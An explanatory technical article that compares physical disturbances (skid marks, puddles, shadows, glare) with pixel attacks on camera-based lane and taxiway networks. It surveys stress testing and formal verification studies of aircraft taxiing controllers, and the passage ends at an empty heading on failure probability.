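# Skid marks, puddles and reflections: how robust learned perception is to rare but physically plausible disturbances

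## What the disturbances are and how they differ from pixel attacks

Many cars and a few experimental aircraft steer by camera. In a car, software finds the lines that bound the traffic lane, a task known as *lane detection*, and keeps the car between them. On an airfield, similar software finds the painted centreline of a taxiway or runway and steers the aircraft along it. Engineers usually train a neural network to find these lines rather than write rules for what a painted line looks like. They collect thousands of images with known answers and adjust the network's weights until its outputs match. *Learned perception* is a general term for software trained on examples, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into estimates such as where the lane or centreline lies.

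Such a network usually performs well on images that resemble its examples, but roads and runways supply plenty that don't. Tyres leave skid marks, rain leaves puddles, fences cast striped shadows, and the evening sun shines straight into the lens. Each of these is a *physical disturbance*, a change in the scene or its lighting that can occur in the world and alters what the sensor records. Much of the research on misleading neural networks has instead studied *pixel attacks*, which are changes computed to mislead a network and applied directly to the numbers of a digital image. Because of how images form, someone who knows how a network holds up against pixel attacks still knows rather little about how it copes with a wet road.

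### From the scene to the steering command

Light from the scene enters the lens, a sensor turns it into a grid of numbers, a network computes an estimate from the grid, and a controller uses the estimate to move the wheel or rudder. Two aircraft systems show this chain clearly because the estimate is just two numbers. *Crosstrack error* is the vehicle's sideways distance from the line it should follow. *Heading error* is the angle between the direction the vehicle points and the direction of that line.

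The larger system is Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates both errors from a camera on the aircraft's right wing. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) describe how a handwritten controller computes a steering angle from the two estimates.

The other system, the *small taxi network*, came from Stanford. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built it for a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s and takes one picture a second. Before the network receives a picture, software shrinks it:

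1. It crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. It resizes the rest to 128 by 256 pixels and converts it to grey.
3. It cuts the result into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
4. It shifts all 128 values so that their mean is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The network estimates the crosstrack error *d* in metres and the heading error *θ* in degrees, and the controller sets the rudder to *r* = 0.015*d* + 0.008*θ*. For an aircraft 2 m off the line and pointing 5° away from it, the command is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

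Step 3 makes each value depend on only the 16 brightest of a box's 256 pixels, so a skid mark on plain, even tarmac could cover 240 of them without changing the value. The mark registers only if it fills nearly the whole box or covers bright paint. But a strip of glare one pixel wide and 16 pixels long sets a box's value by itself.

### How marks, shadows, water and glare alter the image

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to sort disturbances by what they change. It represents the camera image as *I* = *R*(⟨*S*, *X*⟩, *C*), where *S* is the fixed part of the scene, *X* the moving part, *C* the lighting and weather, and *R* the projection onto a flat image. A skid mark changes *S*, a bicycle that hides a lane line changes *X*, and a low sun changes *C*. The paper's benchmark covers 14 kinds of road illusion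 built on this scheme.

**Marks on the surface.** In a camera image, a lane line is a long, thin region that differs in brightness from its surroundings. So are skid marks, cracks and the seams of road repairs. Some of these are darker than the road, whereas paint is lighter, which could help tell them apart. But a worn line on pale concrete has little contrast, and a repair seam can run parallel to the lane for a long way. WisDOT, Wisconsin's transportation department, lists the scars left by removing old markings as a possible challenge for automated vehicles. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's manual of signs and markings, advises agencies that want to accommodate such vehicles to use uniform contrast markings on light-coloured pavement.

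A visible mark may be harmless. Fremont and colleagues at first included a tyre mark of varying position and appearance in their simulated runway, then dropped it because its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. This result applies only to one network and one way of drawing the mark.

**Shadows.** The edge of a shadow is an abrupt change in brightness that moves with the sun. A fence 1 m high casts a shadow about 0.6 m long when the sun is 60° above the horizon, and 5.7 m long at 10°, so long narrow objects such as lamp posts cast dark stripes across the road in the morning and evening. Zhang and colleagues point out that railings can produce a worse pattern, because sunlight passing between the bars forms bright lines on the road that resemble lane markings in shape and colour.

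A taxiing aircraft also casts its own shadow. In simulated runs by Fremont and colleagues, this shadow entered the wing camera's view shortly after noon and moved across the image during the afternoon. Cloud made it much fainter. The aircraft's shadow stays in view for as long as the aircraft holds its course, whereas a lamp post's shadow leaves the view within seconds.

**Water.** A puddle has little colour or texture of its own. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, divide the light that reaches a camera from standing water into four parts: mirror reflection from the surface, scatter from rough parts of the surface, light from particles suspended in the water, and light from the bottom. Surface scatter is very small unless there is wind or a lot of dirt. Light from a lane marking under the puddle belongs to the fourth part, so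 the marking is harder to see when the mirror reflection is strong.

Fresnel's equations, which the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out in the nineteenth century, give the reflected share. The Ocean Optics Web Book, an online textbook, states them for unpolarised light on flat water. Let *θ*ᵢ be the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, and *θ*ₜ the angle of the ray inside the water, with sin *θ*ₜ = sin *θ*ᵢ / *n* and a refractive index *n* of 1.33. Then

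*R* = ½ [ sin²(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₜ) / sin²(*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ₜ) + tan²(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ₜ) / tan²(*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ₜ) ]

and for a camera that points straight down, *R* = ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))² = (0.33/2.33)², or about 2%. For a camera 1.5 m above the road and water 5 m ahead, *θ*ᵢ is arctan(5/1.5) = 73.3° and *θ*ₜ is 46.1°. The two fractions in the bracket come to 0.28 and 0.08, and half their sum is 0.18.

| Position of the water (camera 1.5 m high) | Angle from vertical | Share of light reflected | Share of light from below that gets out |
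|---|---|---|---|
| Directly below | 0° | 2% | 98% |
| 5 m ahead | 73.3° | 18% | 82% |
| 10 m ahead | 81.5° | 40% | 60% |
| 20 m ahead | 85.7° | 63% | 37% |

Only the ratio of distance to height matters, so a camera 3 m up gets the 40% figure from water 20 m away.

The percentages understate how much contrast a painted line loses, because the sky is so much brighter than the road. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, an evenly overcast sky has brightness 1, tarmac scatters back 10% of the light that falls on it, and white paint scatters back 50%. On a dry road the paint has brightness 0.5 and the tarmac 0.1, a ratio of 5 to 1. If clear, flat water covers both 20 m ahead, the mirrored sky adds 0.63 to each and at most 37% of the light from below gets out, so the paint has brightness of about 0.82 and the tarmac about 0.67. The ratio falls to roughly 1.2 to 1, and the flooded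 tarmac is brighter than dry paint. At 5 m the ratio is still a little over 2 to 1, so a line that vanished in the distance can reappear as the car gets close.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the same physics to detect water. *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections* (Rankin and Matthies, 2010) describes software that looks for water about 20 to 100 m ahead of an unmanned ground vehicle, where reflected light dominates. For each candidate patch of ground, the software works out which point of the sky a water surface would reflect there and compares that point's colour with the patch's.

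Skylight is partly polarised, up to 90% in some directions according to Nguyen and colleagues. According to the equations, water 5 m ahead reflects 28% of light polarised across the plane of reflection and 8% of light polarised within it. The same puddle can therefore look quite different as the sun moves or the road turns, even when it reflects only sky.

Puddles usually reflect more than sky. For *Single Image Water Hazard Detection using FCN with Reflection Attention Units*, Han, Nguyen and colleagues collected photographs of puddles that reflect clouds, trees and red fences. One puddle changes texture between two photographs because it reflects a different part of the trees. They argue that ordinary convolutional networks, which recognise objects by distinctive structures and patterns, are poorly suited to a surface whose pattern depends on what it reflects. At night, puddles often reflect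 lamps or headlights. Ripples stretch these reflections towards the camera, roughly the direction in which lane lines run, and street lamps can be white or yellow, like lane lines.

Water can mislead a network's estimate of where the lane lies, and it can also be a hazard itself. A deep puddle can damage a vehicle's mechanical and electronic parts, and robotaxis have driven into floods. Training a lane network to give the same answer with and without a puddle helps it locate the lane but does not keep the car out of the water. Depth is also hard to judge from a distance, because when most of the light coming off the water is reflected sky, very little of the image depends on what lies beneath.

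**Glare.** A sensor cannot record values above a maximum, which we take to be 1. Suppose a painted line would read 0.8 and the tarmac 0.4, and the sun, either direct or reflected off a wet road, adds 0.7 to both. The true values are 1.5 and 1.1, but the sensor records 1 for each, so the line is missing from the data and no later processing can recover it. A camera can avoid this by shortening its exposure, but that darkens the rest of the image. At a quarter of the exposure, paint and tarmac outside the glare read 0.2 and 0.1, so the line is still there but with a quarter of its former contrast. Software that rescales brightness can partly restore that contrast.

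### Pixel attacks and their bound

A pixel attack adds a small positive or negative number to each value in the image. The *perturbation bound* *δ* is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on the scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so |*x̃*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every pixel *i*, where *x̃* is the added pattern. Julian and colleagues often used *δ* = 0.035, about nine steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital photograph. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely sequence of image changes that ends in failure. They used bounded pixel changes as a convenient stand-in for whatever might go wrong with the picture, not to model a human attacker. They named large skid marks and reflective puddles as disturbances still to test.

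A pixel attack is a poor stand-in for a skid mark. In an invented example using the small taxi network's 128-pixel image, a heavy skid mark crosses the painted line and darkens 6 pixels by 0.4 each. A pixel attack at its full limit changes all 128 pixels, but only by 0.035 each.

| Measure of the change | Skid mark | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one pixel (maximum norm) | 0.4 | 0.035 |
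| Root of the summed squares (Euclidean norm) | 0.4 × √6 = 0.98 | 0.035 × √128 = 0.40 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | 2.4 | 4.5 |

The mark lies more than eleven times outside the bound. It is also the larger change in the Euclidean norm, though only by a factor of about 2.5, and by the plain sum it is the smaller one. "Small" has no meaning here until someone picks a measure. (Restoring the mean brightness to 0.5 afterwards would lift every pixel by about 0.019 and bring the mark's first two figures to 0.38 and 0.96, which changes nothing of substance.)

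Raising *δ* to 0.4 would admit the mark, but also far too many other images. The permitted images around a mid-grey image form a box in 128 dimensions, and the new box has about 10¹³⁵ times the volume of the old one. It contains checkerboards of near-black and near-white that no runway could produce. Worse, it contains realistic pictures of a different situation. If paint has a pixel value of 0.8 and tarmac 0.4, a change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to erase the centreline and draw another one 3 m to the left. The correct crosstrack error for that picture is different, so a network that kept its original estimate would be wrong. An accurate network therefore cannot be stable over the whole box.

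The skid mark can be described with perhaps six numbers, two for position and one each for length, width, angle and darkness. All the images it can produce form a thin, curved sheet inside that enormous box. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. They wrote a renderer that computes how each pixel responds to a small change in the lighting or in an object's shape, then followed those derivatives towards scenes that an image classifier gets wrong. Changing only the lighting made the classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt. In images whose most-altered pixel had changed by about 0.82, pixel attacks looked like noise, while the changes to lighting and geometry still looked like photographs.

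Physical disturbances differ from pixel attacks in size and spatial structure, which are visible in a single image, and also in how they persist from frame to frame. A computed pattern can change completely between images, whereas a skid mark stays in place on the ground, and its image grows and moves down the frame as the aircraft approaches. At 5 m/s and one image per second, a mark 20 m ahead appears in about four images before the aircraft reaches it, and any error it causes may well have the same sign in all four.

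Physical disturbances and pixel attacks also differ in how likely they are. Julian and colleagues modelled the probability of image changes with a bell curve centred on no change, so small changes count as more likely than large ones. The likelihoods they report imply a standard deviation of 0.01. Our skid mark, with its change of 0.4, would lie 40 standard deviations out and practically never occur, yet they list skid marks among the ordinary features of real taxiways. The probability of a physical disturbance has to be based on how often its causes occur in the world, such as rain, low sun over the end of the runway, or aircraft braking hard. Zhang and colleagues took a step in this direction when they ranked their illusions using how often each one appears in large driving datasets, together with American and British crash records that list shadows, dazzle and obstructed views as contributing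 factors.

Physical disturbances can also be deliberate, so intent doesn't fully separate them from pixel attacks. A puddle is accidental, and a pixel attack in the strict sense requires someone with access to the data between camera and network, but an attacker can also paint a false line on a road to mislead the system. The lighting that Liu and colleagues computed is another mixed case, because it is physically possible but was identified only through a deliberate search.

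The kind of change largely determines the kind of test. The box that *δ* defines has a simple mathematical description, so researchers can attempt *formal verification*, which seeks either a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set or a counterexample. The set of images that some real arrangement of tarmac, water and sun could produce has no such simple description, so testers can instead use *falsification*, an automated search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. Fremont and colleagues searched this way over time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. They stress that the failures they found, unlike pixel-level examples, could easily arise in the real world.

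This kind of search needs a renderer, so it has a *simulation gap*, the difference between how a system behaves on rendered images and on real ones. Liu and colleagues wrote their renderer assuming matt surfaces and light that bounces once between source and camera. Those assumptions are reasonable for a T-shirt, but they exclude puddles, which reflect their surroundings like a mirror.

### Why offline and closed-loop tests can disagree

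An *offline test* scores a network on recorded images. In a *closed-loop test*, the network's output steers the vehicle and so determines the next image. Offline tests are far easier to run, but they might not rank disturbances in the same order as closed-loop tests. A short calculation with the small taxi network's controller shows why.

Suppose one disturbance shifts the crosstrack estimate 1 m to the left in every image, and another alternates between 1 m left and 1 m right. Both score the same offline, with an average absolute error of 1 m. In a closed loop, the controller responds to the steady shift by steering until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft running along a line 1 m from the true centre. The alternating shift makes the rudder twitch, but its effects largely cancel. Heading errors can also do more damage than their offline score suggests. A constant error of 5°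 adds 0.04 to the rudder command, and the aircraft has to be 0.04/0.015 = 2.7 m off the centreline before the crosstrack term balances it.

A second mechanism is the change in camera position. Recorded images come from a vehicle that someone drove properly, near the middle of the lane. Once a disturbance has pushed a vehicle aside, its camera views the road from positions that may be rare in both the recording and the training data, and the network's errors may be larger there. Feedback can also correct errors, so a large error in a single frame may have no effect if the next ten frames are clean.

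In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured the disagreement between offline and closed-loop ("online") tests in a driving simulator. They tested three public networks that turn a camera image straight into a steering angle, using more than 700 scenarios and some 350 hours of simulation. The two tests often disagreed. Every large offline error led to a severe safety violation in the closed loop, but the offline test missed many violations in which small errors accumulated until the car left its lane. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as certain types of road or weather, under which offline testing could safely replace closed-loop testing, and found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

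Tests on a real car support the first half of that finding and complicate the second. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the camera images of a moving Volkswagen while a network steered it. Across combinations of disturbance and severity, offline error and closed-loop failure rate had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56. But none of the five combinations with the highest offline error was among the five with the highest failure rate. A filter that removes broad areas of light and dark produced an average squared steering error of only 0.10, but the car collided after 96% of the route. Artificial raindrops on the lens produced an error of 0.80, yet the car finished the route at the highest severity.

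The raindrop results are hard to reconcile with the rule that large offline errors always lead to violations. However, the two studies define large errors and failures differently, and they use different cars, roads and networks. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report only one outcome per severity level, so chance plays some part in any single comparison. The rule may hold only for three networks in one simulator. There is better evidence that serious failures can occur even when offline errors are small, since this happened in both the simulator and the car, and the steering arithmetic gives a reason to expect it.

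## Worst-case search and mathematical proof

A system can pass hundreds of closed-loop tests and still fail under conditions nobody tried. Researchers have applied both falsification and formal verification to the small taxi network, so readers can compare the two kinds of result on one system.

### How the search works

Julian and colleagues began with ordinary tests, running 100 simulations under each of four cloud conditions at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline and pointed up to 20° away from the centreline's direction. After 20 seconds it was 0.287 m from the centreline on average and 1.015 m at worst, and its heading error was under 2° in all 400 runs.

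They then looked for failures with adaptive stress testing, which works like a game for one player. Once a second the player picks a change to the camera image, the network computes a rudder command from the altered image, and the simulator moves the aircraft on. The player wins if the aircraft gets more than 10 m from the centreline before it has gone 200 m down the taxiway. A reinforcement-learning program plays the game many times and learns from the scores which moves work. The reward function sets those scores:

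- A step on which the aircraft fails scores 0.
- A step on which the run simply continues scores log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the likelihood assigned to the image change *a*.
- A run that ends without a failure scores −*α* − *β* × (remaining distance to a failure), with very large *α* and *β*.

Because *α* and *β* are so large, even a very improbable failure scores better than no failure. The distance term gives near misses a better score, which helps before the program finds its first failure. The sum of the logarithms of several probabilities is the logarithm of their product. So if the image changes are independent of each other, a failed run's total score is the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence, and the most likely failure scores best.

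Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It reveals a weakness that engineers can fix, and it sets an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, so a system with many unlikely ways to fail can still fail often.

An image has 128 pixels to change, which is too many for trial and error. Julian and colleagues therefore let the player choose only *δ* and left the pattern itself to Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. For the current image *x* and a network *f* that turns images into rudder commands, they wanted the pattern *x̃* that would

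maximise *f*(*x* + *x̃*) − *f*(*x*), with |*x̃*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every pixel *i*.

Marabou handles only yes-or-no queries. Given a number *ε*, it either returns a permitted pattern that raises the rudder command by at least *ε* or proves that none exists. The researchers ran ten queries in parallel with evenly spaced values of *ε*, then repeated this within the gap between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no" until the gap was below 0.003. A negative *δ* represented a push of the rudder the other way. The queries were fast because the network is small, with only 32 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero.

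That leaves the order of the pushes. With two choices per second there are about 10¹² possible sequences in 40 seconds, so the program samples them with Monte Carlo tree search. At each position *s* it usually takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* √(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the average score that has followed the move so far, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts uses of the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves the program has rarely tried, so it keeps coming back to them. When it reaches a new position, it plays out the rest of the run at random and updates the averages of all the moves that led there. A search took between one and six hours on a desktop computer.

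### What the search found

| Values of *δ* available at each step | Seconds to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.020 | none found | |
| ±0.027 | none found | |
| ±0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| ±0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| ±0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| ±0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 0, ±0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| ±0.012, ±0.035 | 35 | −213.9 |
| ±0.007, ±0.021, ±0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

At 0.040 the player can win by pushing left every time. At 0.035 a constant push is too weak, but the search found a less obvious way to win, which was to turn the aircraft right and then swing it hard left across the centreline and off the left side of the taxiway. When the player had six values to choose from, the aircraft weaved back and forth until one swing carried it off the taxiway.

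The failures depend on carefully computed patterns. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou's patterns with the most effective of 5,000 random ones per image, a search that took about as much computing time, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline at *δ* = 0.035. This is mildly reassuring about random sensor noise but has no bearing on puddles, which change fewer pixels by much more.

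The threshold between 0.027 and 0.028 is uncertain because each Marabou proof covers a single image and the tree search covers only some of the sequences. In the last three rows of the table, all three searches had ±0.035 among their options, so they could have found the 21-second failure with a score of −147.9, but they returned less likely failures, with scores below −210. Koren and colleagues warn that the method can settle on a local optimum, and here it evidently did. Because a search can miss the likeliest failure, its results don't limit how likely other failures could be, and finding none at 0.027 does not mean that none exists.

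Julian and colleagues also reconstructed full-size taxiway images that would produce the altered pixels. The lines along the taxiway's edges were too dark to make out easily in these images, which suggests that the network relies on them. The second weakness appeared 14 and 15 seconds into one run, when the pixel changes moved the rudder far more than before as the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, the researchers replayed the attack from different starting points along the taxiway. Runs that crossed in a gap reached the taxiway's edge, while the others stayed on the taxiway.

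These two weaknesses probably matter more for real taxiways than any value of *δ*. Dirt, wear and standing water can hide an edge line, and a puddle over one dash joins the gaps on either side into one long gap. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers left puddles and skid marks to future work.

### What the likelihood score measures

The scores in the table fit a simple formula. Each step contributes −0.919 − (*δ*/0.01)²/2, which is the logarithm of their bell curve, measured in units of its standard deviation. The two sequences that make the best comparison are these:

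- 26 steps at 0.028 give 26 × (−0.919 − 3.92) = −125.8.
- 11 steps at 0.040 give 11 × (−0.919 − 8) = −98.1.

The short, strong disturbance therefore counts as more likely than the long, weak one by a factor of *e*²⁷·⁷, or about a trillion. Part of this gap comes from the difference in length, because each extra second lowers a sequence's log-likelihood by 0.919 even if nothing happens in it. Adding 15 undisturbed steps to the short sequence, so that both cover 26 seconds, brings its log-likelihood to −111.9. It is then still more likely, but by a factor of about a million.

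The standard deviation of 0.01 is an assumption, not a value measured on a taxiway. With that value, the 26-step failure is about 10⁻⁴⁴ times as likely as an undisturbed run of the same length, but with 0.02 it is about 10⁻¹¹ times as likely. The score can therefore rank failures under an assumed model, but an airport can't use it to estimate how often they will occur. The score also depends only on *δ*, so a harmless random pattern and Marabou's worst pattern get the same likelihood if both have *δ* = 0.035.

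The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for physical disturbances, because they persist from frame to frame. Suppose, for illustration, that a disturbance of size 0.040 stays in view for four images. If each image is an independent draw, the relative likelihood is *e*⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴. If chance determines only whether the disturbance is present, it is *e*⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. A search that multiplies the likelihoods of the steps will therefore assign lasting disturbances far too low a likelihood and be biased toward brief ones.

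Adaptive stress testing doesn't require this choice. In one example from Koren and colleagues, the player controls both the sensor noise and how a pedestrian moves across a road. A player could also place a puddle on the taxiway at the start and be penalized for it once, and the renderer would then produce all the later images. This would need a realistic model of puddles and how often they occur, and Koren and colleagues list the need for accurate models as one of the method's limitations.

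### Proof with an image generator

Because there is no formula for realistic runway images, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates them. This network is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that another network, the discriminator, can't tell from the originals. It takes the aircraft's crosstrack error *p* and heading error *θ*, plus two numbers called latent variables, which represent whatever else can differ between two images from the same position, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

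The training set was 10,000 simulator images from one 200 m stretch of runway, shrunk to the 128 pixels that the small taxi network uses. Katz and colleagues then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools accept only simple designs. By feeding its output straight into the taxi network, they got a combined network with four inputs instead of 128. With so few inputs, they could check the closed loop step by step:

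1. They divided the possible crosstrack and heading errors into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verification program computed the smallest and largest steering angle *φ* that the combined network could produce, for any position in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
3. They put these extremes into the equations of motion, *p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ* and *θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*, with a speed *v* of 5 m/s, a distance *L* of 5 m between the front and back wheels, and a time step Δ*t* of 0.05 seconds. Twenty such steps cover the second between one image and the next, so the result was a list of all the cells the aircraft could be in a second later.
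4. They followed these links from cell to cell.

They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre. For the first property, they marked every cell more than 10 m from the centreline as a failure, then repeatedly marked every cell that could lead to a marked one until there were no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. For the second, they started from all the cells in a starting region and followed the links forward until the set of possible cells stopped changing.

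The first property held for every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was fairly small. The exceptions were cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. For the second property, an aircraft that starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction always reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

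This approach avoids the independence problem. Step 2 allows the latent variables to take any value every second, so the proof covers variations that last the whole run as well as ones that change from second to second. It also needs no probabilities. However, the method is conservative because it rounds everything up to whole cells, so it may fail to clear a start that is safe.

### If the generator never drew a puddle

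Julian and colleagues used pixel changes of 0.028 to make this network steer the aircraft off the taxiway, while Katz and colleagues proved that it keeps the aircraft on the runway. These results can both be right because they concern different images, and the steering law and the model of aircraft motion also differ somewhat. The proof holds for every image the generator can produce, and there is no reason to expect the generator to produce Marabou's patterns.

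For the same reason, the proof does not show whether the controller is safe on a runway with a puddle. The training images came from a single stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and other times of day to future work.

Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers its subject. For each training image, they computed the closest image the generator could draw, with a distance of 1 corresponding to a single pixel changed from black to white. The generator's *recall* is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of an image it can draw. Recall showed that an earlier version of the generator drew only the gaps between the dashes and not the dashes. But recall compares the generator only with its own training images, so if none of them contain puddles, a generator can have perfect recall and never draw one.

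Katz and colleagues suggest combining the generator with pixel noise, which might extend the proof to images close to the generated ones. But the search found a failure with pixel changes of 0.028, so a proof that allows that much noise in every image would very probably fail. Covering the heavy skid mark in the earlier example would mean allowing changes of 0.4.

The more promising route is to train the generator on wet runways, with latent variables for a puddle's position, size and reflection. Each new variable adds a dimension that the verification program has to split into pieces, so the work grows steeply. The guarantee would also still rest on a learned model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that when a specification contains a neural network, the quality of the guarantee depends on the quality of that network. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic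 World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) adds that latent variables are meant to make generated images diverse, while a proof needs a tight set of images with a physical basis.

Even without puddles, the proof is hard to extend from one image per second to a realistic camera's frame rate. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis at higher rates. The share of positions they could prove safe fell from 90% at one image per second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred. More frequent steering normally makes an aircraft safer, so the drop comes from the method. In a hundredth of a second the aircraft moves 5 cm, less than the width of a cell. The method rounds the possible positions up to whole cells, so at every step the aircraft can appear to have drifted one cell outwards, and these errors add up.

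Their own method, which treats steering as continuous, brought the share back to 84%. In each cell, it replaces the network with a linear formula plus an error margin. Standard verification tools could neither confirm nor refute that margin for about 80% of the cells, so the 84% is provisional. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) addresses the rounding problem by analysing several steps together. But the problem persists. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a generator-based analysis from 2025 left 38% of the positions unresolved on an emergency-braking benchmark.

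### Proofs about brightness, contrast and weather

Some changes to an image are simple enough to write down, and then a proof needs no generator. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this for a prototype from Airbus that sorts small grey images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. For each of the 1,145, the researchers used Marabou to ask whether a change of a given kind and size could alter the answer:

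- *Noise* changes every pixel independently by up to a set amount, like a pixel attack.
- *Brightness* adds the same amount to every pixel.
- *Contrast* stretches or shrinks every pixel's difference from a fixed grey level, by up to a set fraction.

| Change | Largest size | Proved robust | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
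| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The rows for brightness and noise cover 1,097 images, because the analysis timed out on the other 48. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, since brightness and contrast vary unpredictably outdoors.

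Some of the difference follows from the definitions. Noise of up to 0.05 includes every brightness change of up to 0.05, along with an enormous number of other patterns, so the classifier can't withstand noise in more images than it withstands brightness changes of the same size. Comparing noise of up to 0.05 with brightness changes of up to 0.5 is more informative. The classifier withstood the noise in 21% of images and the brightness changes, which were ten times larger but uniform across the image, in 87%.

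Elboher and colleagues encoded a uniform change in brightness by adding one extra input to the network and connecting it to every pixel with a weight of 1. But shadows, marks and glare vary across an image. The same construction would describe a shadow of fixed shape and any depth if the weights were 1 inside the shadow's outline and 0 outside it. It would not describe a moving shadow, because a pixel's value doesn't change in proportion to the position of the shadow's edge. Their definition of brightness also allows pixel values beyond white, whereas a real sensor saturates at white, which is how glare erases a line.

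Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used a renderer to get more realistic changes. They worked in the driving simulator CARLA with small networks that steer a car directly from camera images. From the same camera position they rendered one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or with a low sun, and then considered every blend of the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s* (*x*_condition − *x*_clear), with *s* between 0 and 1.

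Only the strength *s* is unknown, so the verification program has a very small set to cover. It computes limits on how far the steering can deviate from its value in clear conditions. Ghalan and colleagues averaged this deviation over positions along the route and compared it with the steady error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

Of these studies, the one with the low-sun condition comes closest to a proof about shadows. The sun was so low that the terrain shaded the entire road, so the condition tests how a network copes with dim light but not with shadow edges that resemble lane lines.

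On a simulated highway, the proofs matched the test drives in all six cases that involved a disturbance. But on a second road with tighter corners, a network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in both fog and low sun, even though its computed steering bias at full strength was within the limit, at 0.69 of the tolerance for fog and 0.37 for low sun. The bias peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at *s* = 0.41 for fog and 1.87 times at *s* = 0.60 for low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the lane departures to these intermediate strengths.

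That explanation doesn't quite work, because the laps used the full-strength conditions, for which the computed bias was acceptable, and nobody drove at the intermediate strengths. The method flagged the right cases, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Errors to the left on one bend and to the right on another cancel when averaged over the route, even if either is large enough to take the car out of its lane. A drifting car also records images from positions that the calculation may not include.

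There were disagreements in the other direction too. A network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the method did not certify it. The program had found combinations in which the fog or darkness varied from place to place along the road and always pushed the steering the same way. Patchy fog does exist, so the case is worth considering, although a pattern tuned to the network's errors at 133 separate positions is unlikely to occur.

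The blends only approximate weather. If full fog lets through 80% of the light from an object 10 m away and 33% from one 50 m away, an even blend of the clear and foggy images corresponds to 90% and 66%. Fog of half the density would let through 89% and 57%, so the blend shows distant lane lines too clearly.

Blending handles skid marks much as it handles shadows. Blending an image of a clean road with one of a marked road produces the mark at every darkness, which is realistic enough. Blending two images with the mark in different places produces two faint marks instead of one mark somewhere in between, so each position would need its own proof. Rain didn't fit the method because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time. Ghalan and colleagues leave glare to future work.

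### Calculating the probability of failure

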